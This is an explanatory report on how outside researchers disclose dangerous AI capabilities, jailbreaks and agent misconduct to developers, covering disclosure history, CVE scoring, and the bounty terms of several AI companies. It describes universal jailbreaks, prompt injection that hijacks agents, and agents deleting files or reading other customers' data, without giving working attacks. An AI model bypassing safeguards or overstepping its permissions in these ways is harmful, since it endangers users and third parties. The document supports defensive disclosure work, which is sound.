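# Reporting dangerous AI capabilities to developers: intake procedures, disclosure policies and protection for independent researchers

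## What researchers report, and the software practice it borrows from

Developers of large AI models test them before release for abilities that could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. The tests miss some of these abilities, and people outside the company later find some of the ones missed. Reporting such a finding to the developer, so that someone can act on it before it spreads, is a new practice. Most of its methods come from software security, where researchers and vendors have spent more than thirty years working out how to report a weakness without revealing it to attackers.

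Suppose a microbiologist with no tie to any AI company subscribes to a public chatbot and uses it for her own work. She notices that, without being tricked, it will troubleshoot a laboratory procedure with an obvious use in weapons, and that its corrections go beyond anything she could have found in the literature. She now has to decide whom to tell. The developer has a security address, which may be meant for reports of stolen passwords and broken web pages, and a button under each answer for complaints about content. It may also run an invitation-only bounty program. A government agency might want to know, and so might rival companies whose models could do the same. She could reach all of them by posting her transcript online, but that would also make it available to the public.

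Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI failures and consulted 49 experts. They found that even experienced AI researchers struggle to work out where to send a finding. They also found that developers often keep two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report, and that many people simply post jailbreaks (prompts that make a model's safeguards fail) on social media.

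### Three kinds of finding

The microbiologist has a capability report, a claim that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not a safeguard should have stopped it. The ability itself is usually called a dual-use capability, because the same skill serves legitimate work and serious harm. The term has no settled definition. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for a reporting system in the United States, borrows its wording from a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order referred to high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples were substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, enabling powerful automated cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Many of the experts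 interviewed for the proposal called current definitions too vague. A company unsure what qualifies may report everything and overwhelm the recipient, or hold back for fear that legal protection will not cover what it sends.

If the chatbot had refused at first and she had found a phrasing that got around the refusal, she would have a bypass report, which shows that a safeguard failed. Bypass and capability reports overlap, since a bypass matters most when it exposes a dangerous capability, but they require different responses. The developer can answer a bypass report by strengthening the safeguard. When a capability report concerns a model that had no relevant safeguard, the developer must first decide whether it should have one.

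Other reports concern the actions of an AI agent, which is a model connected to tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent may delete files, read another customer's data or attack a system that nobody told it to touch. The person reporting this describes an event, which usually left logs and sometimes harmed someone, and doesn't need to show that any user wanted harm.

Company programs are better suited to reports of bypasses and agent misconduct than to reports of capabilities, because security teams know how to process evidence that something crossed a boundary. In a capability report, nothing crossed a boundary, because the model did what the user asked and the user was allowed to ask. Even for bypasses, though, the programs are not well suited. In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) tallied the AI problems named in AI vendors' disclosure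 policies. Where vendors framed a problem as the breach of a security goal, such as access to another customer's data, they accepted reports of it 91% of the time. Of the eleven vendors that mentioned jailbreaks, three accepted reports of them. Some companies take jailbreak reports through a separate channel with its own terms.

Procedures for reporting capabilities are even less developed. In the survey by Longpre and colleagues, the four forms run by developers (one each at Anthropic and Google, two at OpenAI) covered vulnerabilities or safety incidents but not hazards, the category that includes the microbiologist's finding. The forms that did cover hazards belonged to public databases and other outside bodies, which had no power to change a model.

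### Flaw, vulnerability, hazard and incident

*Flaw* is the broadest of these terms. Longpre and colleagues use it for any conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An *incident* is an event that has caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Their glossary defines both *hazard* and *vulnerability* as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident; safety engineers prefer *hazard*, and security professionals prefer *vulnerability*.

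In practice, "vulnerability" has a narrower meaning in software security. The CVE program, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, covers only weaknesses that someone can exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the affected component. The microbiologist's finding doesn't meet that definition, because the chatbot leaked no data, altered no records and stayed online. She has found a hazard, which counts as a flaw only if the developer had a stated or implied policy against giving such help. An intake form that requires her to name a vulnerability therefore doesn't fit her report.

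A researcher's relationship to the developer matters as well as what she found. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, sort evaluators by their distance from the developer into in-house staff, contracted second parties, and third parties with no contract, with grey areas in between. A contracted evaluator normally has a named contact, agreed access and a duty of confidentiality. An employee who believes the company is hiding a danger may have seen internal documents, and he owes duties to his employer. Whistleblower law, where it applies, governs what he may tell a regulator.

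An independent researcher is neither an employee nor a contractor of the developer. She works through the public product, under terms of service that may forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection. Unless the developer offers a safe harbor (a promise not to sue or suspend people who test in good faith), she proceeds at her own risk. One reason to accept outside testing is that there are far more potential testers outside a company than inside it. Longpre and colleagues add that outsiders bring wider expertise, have no conflict of interest and can respond quickly when a new problem appears.

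### Coordinated vulnerability disclosure

AI companies have borrowed coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) from the software industry. Someone who finds a weakness in a product writes privately to the vendor, naming the affected version and the steps that trigger the fault. The vendor confirms that a person has read the report, and the two sides agree on a timetable or follow one the vendor has published.

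Engineers then try to reproduce the fault on their own machines. If they can't, they ask for more detail or close the report. Otherwise, they judge how serious the fault is and write a fix. Once users can install the fix, the vendor and the finder publish details of the fault, often on an agreed day and with credit to the finder. If a vendor does not answer, or the same fault is in several vendors' products, a coordinator can take over the report and pass it to everyone affected.

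Keeping a flaw private at first protects users while no fix exists, and the prospect of publication puts pressure on a vendor that would rather do nothing. This sequence has worked for at least one finding about a language model. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) recounts that researchers who found a way to make ChatGPT reproduce text memorised from its training data told OpenAI privately and published only after 90 days.

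This bargain came after a long quarrel. The US defence research agency DARPA set up the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disabled a good part of the early internet. CERT/CC took in reports and alerted vendors, but it held back the details until a fix was ready, and vendors had no deadline for producing one. Some researchers lost patience and began publishing full details immediately, sometimes with working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq, which started in 1993.

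Supporters of this "full disclosure" argued that attackers often knew of the weakness already and that only publicity made vendors act. Vendors answered that publication helped attackers who had not known about it. In 2001 Scott Culp, a security manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy". By then CERT/CC had moved towards the supporters' position. From 2000 its policy was to publish 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, with exceptions for unusual cases. Longpre and colleagues cite later research that gives the supporters some backing, finding that disclosure greatly accelerated the release of patches.

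A bug bounty pays for reports that qualify, while a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP) offers a reporting channel and rules without payment. Netscape paid for bug reports in 1995, but bounties spread widely only in the 2010s, when platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd began to run them for other companies. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) gave the field a manual. Governments have since made parts of the practice compulsory. US civilian agencies must have a disclosure policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to run a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process.

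### What CVE and CVSS do

Once a weakness is public, thousands of organisations have to work out whether it affects them. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives each publicly known vulnerability a single identifier, so that a hospital, a software vendor and a newspaper know they mean the same fault. The non-profit MITRE Corporation has managed CVE since 1999. It authorises other organisations to issue identifiers for products in their own area and handles disputes itself.

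The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) adds a severity score from 0 to 10, based partly on whether an attacker needs a login or physical access and how badly an attack would compromise confidentiality, integrity and availability. Companion lists name the affected product and the type of underlying weakness, so administrators can check a new entry against their own machines and decide what to patch first.

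Machine-learning flaws have fitted poorly into the CVE catalogue. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) discussed, as a hypothetical, what would happen if such flaws received CVE identifiers. Three years later, Cattell and colleagues could point to two that had. One involved copying a model used by the email-security company Proofpoint, and the other involved a language model that let attackers run their own code. When Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT published a note about it, but the flaw received no CVE identifier. Part of the problem is that most people use models through online services. They cannot see which version they are using, and once the company fixes a flaw, nobody outside the company can reproduce it.

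### Where a model strains the process

Five features of AI models disturb the sequence from private report to published repair.

The report itself may be hazardous. A software exploit loses most of its value once users install the patch, but a correct weapons procedure still works no matter how the developer changes the model. Possessing child sexual abuse material, including generated images, may be a crime even when it is held as evidence, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems gave researchers any guidance about such material.

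A model's behaviour is probabilistic, so it may refuse a prompt on one attempt and answer it fully on the next. Reproducing a fault therefore means measuring how often it occurs. Cattell and colleagues draw a comparison with spam filters: everyone expects a filter to make mistakes, so a report of one missed email is nearly useless, but a report that gives a reliable way to evade the filter is valuable.

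The severity of a model's answer depends on its uplift, meaning how much further it takes someone than a search engine, a textbook or a rival model would. Uplift can shrink or grow as those alternatives change, even if the model stays the same.

Developers often cannot patch a model cleanly. A repair may involve retraining it or changing its architecture, and a later version can bring the problem back. If the developer has released the weights (the numerical parameters that let anyone run the model), an update does not remove the copies already in circulation.

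Longpre and Appel note that a flaw in one general-purpose system is often present in similar ones, so one finding may affect many developers. Longpre and colleagues saw little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, so without a shared channel the finder has to notify each company herself. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where a company or agency could subscribe to reports about a given model or type of harm.

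### A new category or the old ones

Cattell and colleagues conclude that AI needs its own process, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. They object mainly that the security definition of a vulnerability leaves out many harms to people. For example, a model that its maker advertises as free of demographic bias may turn out to disfavour a group nobody had tested, yet contain no exploitable weakness. They therefore define a flaw as unexpected behaviour outside the model's intent and scope, which is a narrower test than the "explicit or implicit policy" of *FLARE-AI*. They ask the vendor to state that intent and scope in an extended version of the model card, the document that describes a model's uses and limits.

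Under their scheme, a submitter sends samples of input and output and argues that they violate the card. The vendor first checks that the samples show what the submitter claims, then decides whether the behaviour breaches the card. It may reject a report on statistical grounds, for instance because the submitter picked unrepresentative examples. The submitter can appeal any rejection to an independent panel, which may look at confidential data that the vendor withholds from the submitter. If a report succeeds, its samples go into an automatic test for later versions of the model.

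The panel addresses a weakness in the practice borrowed from software. If a vendor dismisses a software researcher's report, the researcher can publish it and others can check the claim, but with a hosted model the vendor may be the only party able to verify it. Cattell and colleagues planned to try the whole arrangement at the 2024 DEF CON hacker conference, with model cards, statistical reports, vendor responses and a panel for disputes. Longpre and colleagues, who include one of the proposal's authors, regard the event as proof that such structured evaluation is feasible at scale. The organisers also intended to make all the data public, which would be unacceptable for reports about weapons.

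The model card is a weaker basis when the finding is a dangerous capability. The vendor writes the card, and one scope statement that Cattell and colleagues consider acceptable describes a language model with no protections, which puts prompt injection (hostile instructions placed in text that a model reads) out of scope. They also propose a clause that would widen the scope once enough people adopt a use the vendor had not foreseen. Weapons work would never meet that threshold, but it still matters because a handful of people might attempt it.

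Piao and colleagues set out the opposing view, that existing security categories are enough, without fully endorsing it. On this view, a flaw should be judged by the security property that failed. If a command leaks customer data, the vendor should pay to have it fixed, whether the attacker used a prompt injection or an SQL injection, a long-familiar attack on databases. Complaints about harmful text, the argument continues, reflect higher expectations of AI products and have little to do with security; nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting abusive letters. *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems*, a Stanford working paper, also favours applying established disclosure policies to machine learning. The dangers it lists, such as data poisoning and the copying of models, are all attacks on the AI system; it does not list dangerous help that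 the system gives its user.

Vendors' behaviour only partly supports the old categories. Of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied, 216 (82%) had no policy text specific to AI, but this is poor evidence because 96 of those 216 had no reporting channel of any kind, so their silence can hardly count as a considered view. Of the 33 bounty programs with public prices for AI findings, 20 used the same price table as for any other bug. However, some vendors send AI reports to a separate address, and OpenAI kept model safety issues out of its bug bounty because, it said, they are not standalone faults that it can fix directly.

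The old security categories work well enough for an agent that reads another customer's files, but they don't cover the microbiologist's case, because her chatbot broke no security property. Coordinated flaw disclosure would help her only if the vendor's model card included a statement that the chatbot's behavior contradicted. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* keeps the procedure of CVD but drops the requirement of a fault. A finder sends evidence to a central coordinator, preferably inside government, which passes noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to respond, before the public learns of the capability. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security and Public Safety* draws on the same software practice.

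Such a scheme allows a response even when nobody can repair the model. In one of the proposal's worked examples, improvements to an open-source biological design tool meaningfully help people design pathogens. There may be no vendor able to withdraw such a tool, so governments use the report to follow progress in the field and develop countermeasures over time. Under the proposal, developers would also adopt clear policies and intake procedures for independent researchers, modelled on software companies' existing vulnerability reporting policies.

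## Which developers accept such reports today, and on what terms

OpenAI and Anthropic both pay outside researchers who defeat their safeguards against biological weapons, but only those they have admitted to a private program. Anthropic also accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks from anyone, but does not pay for them. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) run security programs that exclude jailbreaks. None of these programs has a category for capability reports.

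Developers change their terms often. OpenAI doubled one reward in July 2026, and Anthropic has closed an older disclosure program and now directs reports elsewhere. The dates below show when each company posted its terms, and researchers should check for a newer version before sending a report.

### OpenAI

OpenAI runs three bounty programs. The oldest opened on the Bugcrowd platform in April 2023 and pays for conventional security flaws. A day after the launch, Fortune (2023) reported 14 vulnerabilities and an average payment of $1,287.50, although most rewards were between $200 and $300.

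OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for misuse and safety problems that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). Much of its scope concerns agents. Researchers can report planted text that takes over another user's agent and makes it leak information or do something harmful, provided the attack works at least half the time. They can also report an agent that does forbidden things on OpenAI's own website at scale, or one that does something else with plausible and material harm. The other categories mostly protect the company, covering outputs that reveal proprietary information and ways of evading account suspensions or anti-automation controls. Staff from the safety and security programs sort the reports and can move them between the two.

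OpenAI gave no reward amounts when it announced the program. Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, a short news summary, puts the maximum at $7,500, for reports of severe, consistently reproducible problems that include a suggested fix. Bugcrowd hosts this program too, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*.

OpenAI treats jailbreaks as out of scope, and its examples are trivial, such as getting a model to use rude language or repeat what a search engine would easily find. It will consider paying for other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to "user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A serious weapons jailbreak fits these conditions poorly, because most of the people a weapon would harm don't use the product, and an outsider can seldom identify a discrete fix for a model she cannot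 inspect. OpenAI might still accept such a report, but the researcher can't know that before sending it.

OpenAI runs a separate private program for biology, which began as a series of short contests. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. To qualify, a single prompt had to get answers to all ten of OpenAI's biological and chemical safety questions, starting from a new chat and without triggering moderation. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts would receive $10,000. The next spring, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top reward and reduced the questions to five. OpenAI invited a vetted list of biology testers and also reviewed new applicants.

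On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the program permanent and raised the reward to $50,000. It may also give smaller awards for partial success. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Since 27 July the program has covered only GPT-5.6, so a jailbreak that works only on an earlier model no longer qualifies. OpenAI says it will tell participants when the scope moves to later models.

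The permanent program resolves one complaint in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), which called for bounties to run all year instead of for a month or two. Rich Barton-Cooper is a research manager at MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for many of the leading developers. They advocate reform, but both have reported findings to these companies and describe what happened.

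A permanent program still pays for success at a fixed task. Someone who discovers that a model is unusually good at laboratory work that OpenAI's questions don't cover has not met the challenge, however alarming the discovery is.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's equivalent has grown similarly. Its top reward in 2024 was $15,000, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*. Experienced security researchers had to apply by mid-August and would hear in the autumn whether Anthropic had chosen them. A later round, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offered up to $25,000, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*.

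Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak under its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), posted on 16 March, and accepts applications all year. The company runs the program through HackerOne and requires an NDA. Participants test its Constitutional Classifiers, AI filters that screen users' questions and the model's answers. They receive a list of harmful biological questions and try to find a technique that gets detailed answers to them. Anthropic grades the answers for detail and accuracy on an internal scale and pays accordingly. It also gives participants free access to a copy of its most advanced model with the same filters, for authorised testing only.

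The program's scope under the March 2026 terms is biological, so a chemical or nuclear finding may not qualify. People often describe it as a program for CBRN weapons, and Anthropic described its classifiers that way during the Claude 3.7 round.

Anyone outside the program has to report by email, and Anthropic has published two addresses. Its public security bounty, in terms dated 7 May 2026, covers infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, which Anthropic asks people to report to modelbugbounty@anthropic.com with enough detail to reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), last updated that February, also excludes adversarial testing of models, but it directs jailbreak reports to usersafety@anthropic.com. Neither document mentions the other's address. Anthropic has not achieved one stated aim of the biology program,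 which was to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks already in circulation.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that a researcher who is turned away from the bounties, or who won't accept an NDA, has nowhere to report a weapons jailbreak safely. This overstates the problem at Anthropic, where anyone can email either address. Their complaint is better supported when it comes to what happens after a report is sent. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security bounty submissions within three business days, but it is unclear whether this covers emails about issues the bounty excludes. Neither policy mentions payment for emailed jailbreaks.

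Cyber jailbreaks have a more open channel. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic opened a HackerOne program for people who find ways around Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards. It also redeployed the model that summer, after the US government had reportedly forced it offline within days of launch. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit without signing an NDA, but that Anthropic pays nothing for submissions. Researchers may publish once they and Anthropic agree on timing.

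In announcing this program, Anthropic also set out what its cyber classifiers are supposed to stop, which helps a researcher decide whether she has a bypass at all. It sorts cyber work into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware or sabotage of a power grid, which the classifiers should always block.
- High-risk dual uses, such as writing exploits or breaking into a system during an authorised test. Anthropic expects to block these as well until it can verify who is asking.
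- Low-risk dual uses, such as scanning public systems. The classifiers let many of these through, but also stop a large share as a margin of safety.
- Benign uses, such as patching or reading logs, which they should leave alone.

A model that reads someone's logs is working as intended, while one that writes a working exploit has got past a safeguard. Finding software vulnerabilities is harder to classify. Anthropic wants to block it only when other widely available models could not find the same weakness, so a researcher may need to test those models before she knows whether her finding qualifies. Techniques that reveal Claude's hidden instructions don't qualify, and Anthropic publishes those instructions.

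The announcement names only Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like a channel for CBRN weapons on the same terms. They suspect that government pressure, much more than the severity of the risk, led Anthropic to open the cyber channel. The timing is consistent with that. Anthropic may also have a practical reason for not opening a similar CBRN channel, because participants in the biology program receive a list of dangerous questions that it would not want to give to everyone.

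### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google says it excludes jailbreaks from its bounty because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", as quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave. It therefore considers a disclosure program unsuitable and says users should report bad answers from within the product. Piao and colleagues found two further reasons in Google's policies: a jailbreak affects only the session of the user who performs it, and preventing jailbreaks completely may be infeasible.

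This makes some sense, because a bounty suits faults that engineers can fix one at a time. If a company cannot fix a whole class of faults, it may keep paying for variations on the same trick.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute the premise. They reply that some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples, and that a reporting channel would supply fresh ones. They don't show how well such defences hold up against people who adapt to them. But OpenAI and Anthropic limit the cost by paying in full only for universal jailbreaks that pass a set test. Google's point about the user's own session holds for rude or embarrassing output, which only the person who asked for it sees, but not for weapons, because the people at risk are outside the session. Even if repairs take years, that is a reason not to pay per report, but it doesn't explain why a company would not want to receive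 reports.

The two authors tried the routes that Google offers instead, a thumbs-down button and a legal form. The button has labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe", but users get no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens to their report. The form asks users to explain why the content is unlawful in their country and warns that Google may take no action. Neither has room to describe the method, so a researcher can report only a single bad answer. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google's bounty defines four categories of prompt attack and accepts three of them, while content violations go to separate channels.

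Meta also excludes jailbreaks and problems with model content, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Piao and colleagues quote Meta as rejecting AI problems that "cannot consistently be reproduced". For problems that occur only some of the time, OpenAI's agent program sets a threshold of a 50% success rate, and a developer could apply a similar rule to jailbreaks.

SpaceXAI's bounty also excludes "model issues", but the company directs them to a dedicated email address, safety@x.ai. Barton-Cooper wrote to it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak. He attached screenshots of several responses, with the dangerous parts redacted. The responses included what he describes as clear step-by-step guidance on building a highly destructive chemical weapon. He says he received only an automated reply.

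This is one researcher's account of one email, and it does not establish whether anyone at the company read the message or changed the model afterwards. It still shows that publishing an address is not enough, because the sender of what may have been a very serious report had no way to find out whether it had reached a person.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also cite the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies. For risk assessment, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-. These grades are little help in comparing reporting channels, because they cover much more than the handling of outside reports. Google, for example, received the same grade as OpenAI and Anthropic, which pay for jailbreaks.

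| Program and date of terms | What is in scope | Who may submit | Pay | Where an excluded report goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Public, through Bugcrowd | Up to $7,500, according to Briefly | Security faults go to the Security Bug Bounty; biology jailbreaks need admission to the private program |
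| OpenAI Bio Bounty (July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that pass a set biology challenge, on GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants, under an NDA | $50,000, less for partial success | Safety or Security Bug Bounty |
| Anthropic Model Safety Bug Bounty (March 2026) | Universal jailbreaks that answer set biological questions | Accepted applicants, under an NDA | Up to $35,000 | Security faults go to the security channel |
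| Anthropic cyber jailbreak program (summer 2026) | Cyber jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Other jailbreaks go to Anthropic's email addresses |
| Anthropic security bounty (May 2026) | Faults in infrastructure and code | Public, except people under US sanctions | Yes | modelbugbounty@anthropic.com |
| Google AI bounty, as Longpre and colleagues and Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it | Three of four categories of prompt attack | Public | Yes | Feedback button or legal form |
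| SpaceXAI bounty, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it (August 2026) | Conventional security faults | Outside researchers | Yes | safety@x.ai |

The microbiologist who got a chatbot's help without a jailbreak would do best to email Anthropic, which invites emailed reports of "safety issues" as well as jailbreaks. At OpenAI, she could try the case-by-case exception. Her finding would not qualify for either biology bounty unless she developed it into a universal jailbreak, which would require more dangerous testing than she has done so far.

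### The rest of the industry

Piao and colleagues' study of these policies is still the largest. They drew their 264 companies from nine categories of AI product published by the analyst firm Gartner. For each company, they searched the bounty platforms, the web and security.txt files, which some websites post to tell researchers where to send reports. They coded every passage about AI in the policies they found, and two of them independently coded a sample of 100 passages, with strong agreement. They also used archived copies of the policies to trace 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025.

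Of the companies sampled, 96 (36%) had no reporting channel, 21 offered only a contact address, about 16% had a disclosure program without pay, and 40% ran a bounty program. Forty-eight companies (18%) mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among companies that build their own models, about half mentioned AI and only 8% had no channel.

In the study, 27% of the eleven policies that mention jailbreaks accept reports of them, which amounts to about 1% of all 264 companies. Neither percentage shows what vendors would do in practice, because a company that never mentions jailbreaks may still act on a report of one. Ten policies accept reports of prompt injection and four reject them, while ten accept reports of harmful or insecure output and twelve reject them.

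Vendors gave several reasons for rejecting reports of AI problems. Eight wanted a demonstrable impact on security, seven regarded the behaviour as expected, five cited poor reproducibility, four accepted the risk as low, and two argued that they had no way to patch the problem. Only the last reason resembles Google's main argument about jailbreaks.

Piao and colleagues sort the companies into three profiles. They call 46 companies *proactive* because their policies address AI problems and give researchers some way to report them. Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Hugging Face (the main public site for sharing models), encourage AI reports and explain what they want. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, only add AI products or attack types to their existing lists. The other eight, which included OpenAI at the time, offer a separate channel without rewards.

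The *silent* profile has 115 companies, whose policies don't mention AI. This doesn't always mean that they refuse AI reports. The maker of the coding tool Cursor has fixed a prompt injection flaw, though its policy doesn't mention such flaws, and 49 of the silent companies use a platform whose submission form includes AI categories. The last profile, *restrictive*, has 103 companies: the 96 with no reporting channel and seven that refuse AI reports outright. One of the seven is Tripadvisor, which in 2018 became the first company in the study to mention AI in its policy, in order to exclude it.

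These profiles measure how a company treats attacks on its AI systems, so they are a poor guide for someone who wants to report that a model gives dangerous help. Google and Meta are in the most welcoming group, yet both reject jailbreak reports. Microsoft is also in that group. It had changed its AI terms more often than any other vendor in the study, mainly to refine its rewards and criteria. It publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws and defines some of them closely, such as inputs that reliably produce a highly unexpected output. That is more guidance than most companies give, but it leaves unclear whether Microsoft would accept a report that a model had helped with a weapon.

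There is less evidence on Chinese developers. Piao and colleagues included Huawei and DeepSeek in their sample, and listed Huawei among the companies that accept reports but don't specify whether findings about a model qualify.

Bounties like OpenAI's and Anthropic's are less useful to developers that release their model weights. Anthropic's biology program tests filters that run on the company's own servers, and anyone who downloads a model can run it without such filters. Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, says its list of reportable problems is not exhaustive and that it watches for new kinds of threat. But hosts and app makers usually did not train the models they host or build on. Piao and colleagues recommend that app makers either forward reports to the model's developer or tell researchers which models they use and where that developer takes reports.

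The study stops in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty and Anthropic opened its cyber channel, so it understates what those two companies accept now. Its broader finding is probably less out of date. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the publicly reported incidents matched to vendors, but only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content.

### What the forms allow

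Of the 12 reporting systems Longpre and colleagues surveyed, the four run by developers accept reports only about the developer's own AI systems, while the other eight accept reports about any company's.

Three of the 12 let people report anonymously: Anthropic's security form, CERT/CC and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. This is little help to someone who has found a jailbreak and is afraid to give her name, because Anthropic's security program excludes jailbreaks and the biology bounties at both companies begin with an application.

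Nine reporting systems allow public disclosure. The exceptions are OpenAI's form for reporting content, the system run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Eight systems, including Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, coordinate with other organisations, though this does not necessarily mean that rival developers learn of a flaw.

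The forms also differ in how much information they require. OpenAI's Bugcrowd form has four required fields and Anthropic's has five, while CERT/CC's has 13 and CISA's has 18 to 20. A short form is easier to finish, but it often leaves the developer without facts it needs. Developers told the researchers that to fix a problem, they need to know the model's version, how the person reached it (through a website, an app or another company's product) and the person's location, because local law may matter. Most of the systems have a field only for the model's name or leave such details to an open text box.

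Many of the researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and fewer knew of the outside coordinators. The channels also change. The Anthropic disclosure program that *FLARE-AI* lists in its references has stopped taking submissions, and Anthropic now redirects visitors to its security bounty, which doesn't cover jailbreaks.

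## Setting up the channel: scope, admission, response times and pay

A developer that opens a channel for reports of dangerous capabilities must decide what to accept, whom to admit, how fast to answer and whether to pay. Each choice affects the ones after it. For example, a broad scope requires specialists to read the reports, and a reward open to everyone encourages strangers to test, without supervision, whether a model will help them make weapons.

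The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI) have published joint advice on programs for reporting safeguard bypasses. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, they want developers to review their safeguards internally and deal with the first weaknesses before launching a program. They warn that sorting and managing reports can take a lot of work, and that having a program does not by itself make a model safer. Professional Security notes that the advice draws partly on AISI's experience judging the Gray Swan Agent Red-Teaming Challenge, a contest in attacking AI agents.

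### What to accept

Disclosure policies usually define their scope by listing the company's systems. Anthropic's Responsible Disclosure Policy covers the internet-facing "information systems, applications, or websites" that the company owns, operates or controls. This scope suits reports of a broken login page, but it leaves out capability reports like the microbiologist's. One policy that Piao and colleagues quote is even narrower, accepting a flaw only when a model's output changes "the state of a victim's account or data".

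A developer can accept a capability report without promising to pay for it or change the model, which helps answer the main objection, that such loose definitions will bring in too many reports. The developer also needs the information, because an outsider cannot know whether the company's own tests have already found the same ability. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, argues that programs should decide explicitly how to take in AI findings before the number of submissions forces them to.

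Reports about CBRN weapons and cyberattacks most need a special channel, because a single working answer from a model could do great damage and a public complaint could spread it. Longpre and Appel want a wider scope that also includes safety and trustworthiness flaws. Developers can handle both kinds of report with a single form that feeds separate queues. A report that a hiring tool disfavours women needs a statistician, so it need not wait behind reports that only a biologist can assess.

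Within each domain, the scope should describe behaviour closely enough for a stranger to recognise it. Anthropic's lists for its cyber classifiers are a good model, and they also name related subjects that the classifiers don't cover, such as scams without malware, cheating in games and solving CAPTCHA tests. These lists suit bypass reports better than capability reports, because they describe what a filter should block, and the most valuable capability report may concern an ability that nobody thought to list.

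Developers often restrict a bounty to their newest model. This is reasonable for payment, because it directs effort at the safeguards that staff are working on, but it is a poor rule for accepting reports. People still use older models through programming interfaces and other companies' apps, and an attacker will use whichever version helps most. If the developer has released a model's weights, its guidance should also cover altered copies. *Policy Pulse* makes this point about capable open-weight models that anyone can fine-tune (train further) outside the developer's control. The developer may not be able to fix such a copy, but it can learn from the report before it releases the next model.

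Some findings will not fit any category, so the policy should include a catch-all clause under which finders need only report what happened and why they think it is dangerous. The developer can then decide which team should handle the report. OpenAI's case-by-case exception is a poor model for this clause because it requires the finder to identify a discrete fix.

The following two clauses are illustrations and do not come from any company's policy. The first is a bad one:

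> We accept reports of reproducible security vulnerabilities in our websites, apps and programming interface. Problems with model output, including jailbreaks, are out of scope. Please use the feedback button for these.

Under this clause, the company would hear about an agent that reads another customer's files. It would miss the microbiologist's report, because the feedback button gives her no room to explain what the answers would allow someone to do. It would also miss a weapons jailbreak that works one time in five, even though an attacker can keep trying.

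A better clause might read:

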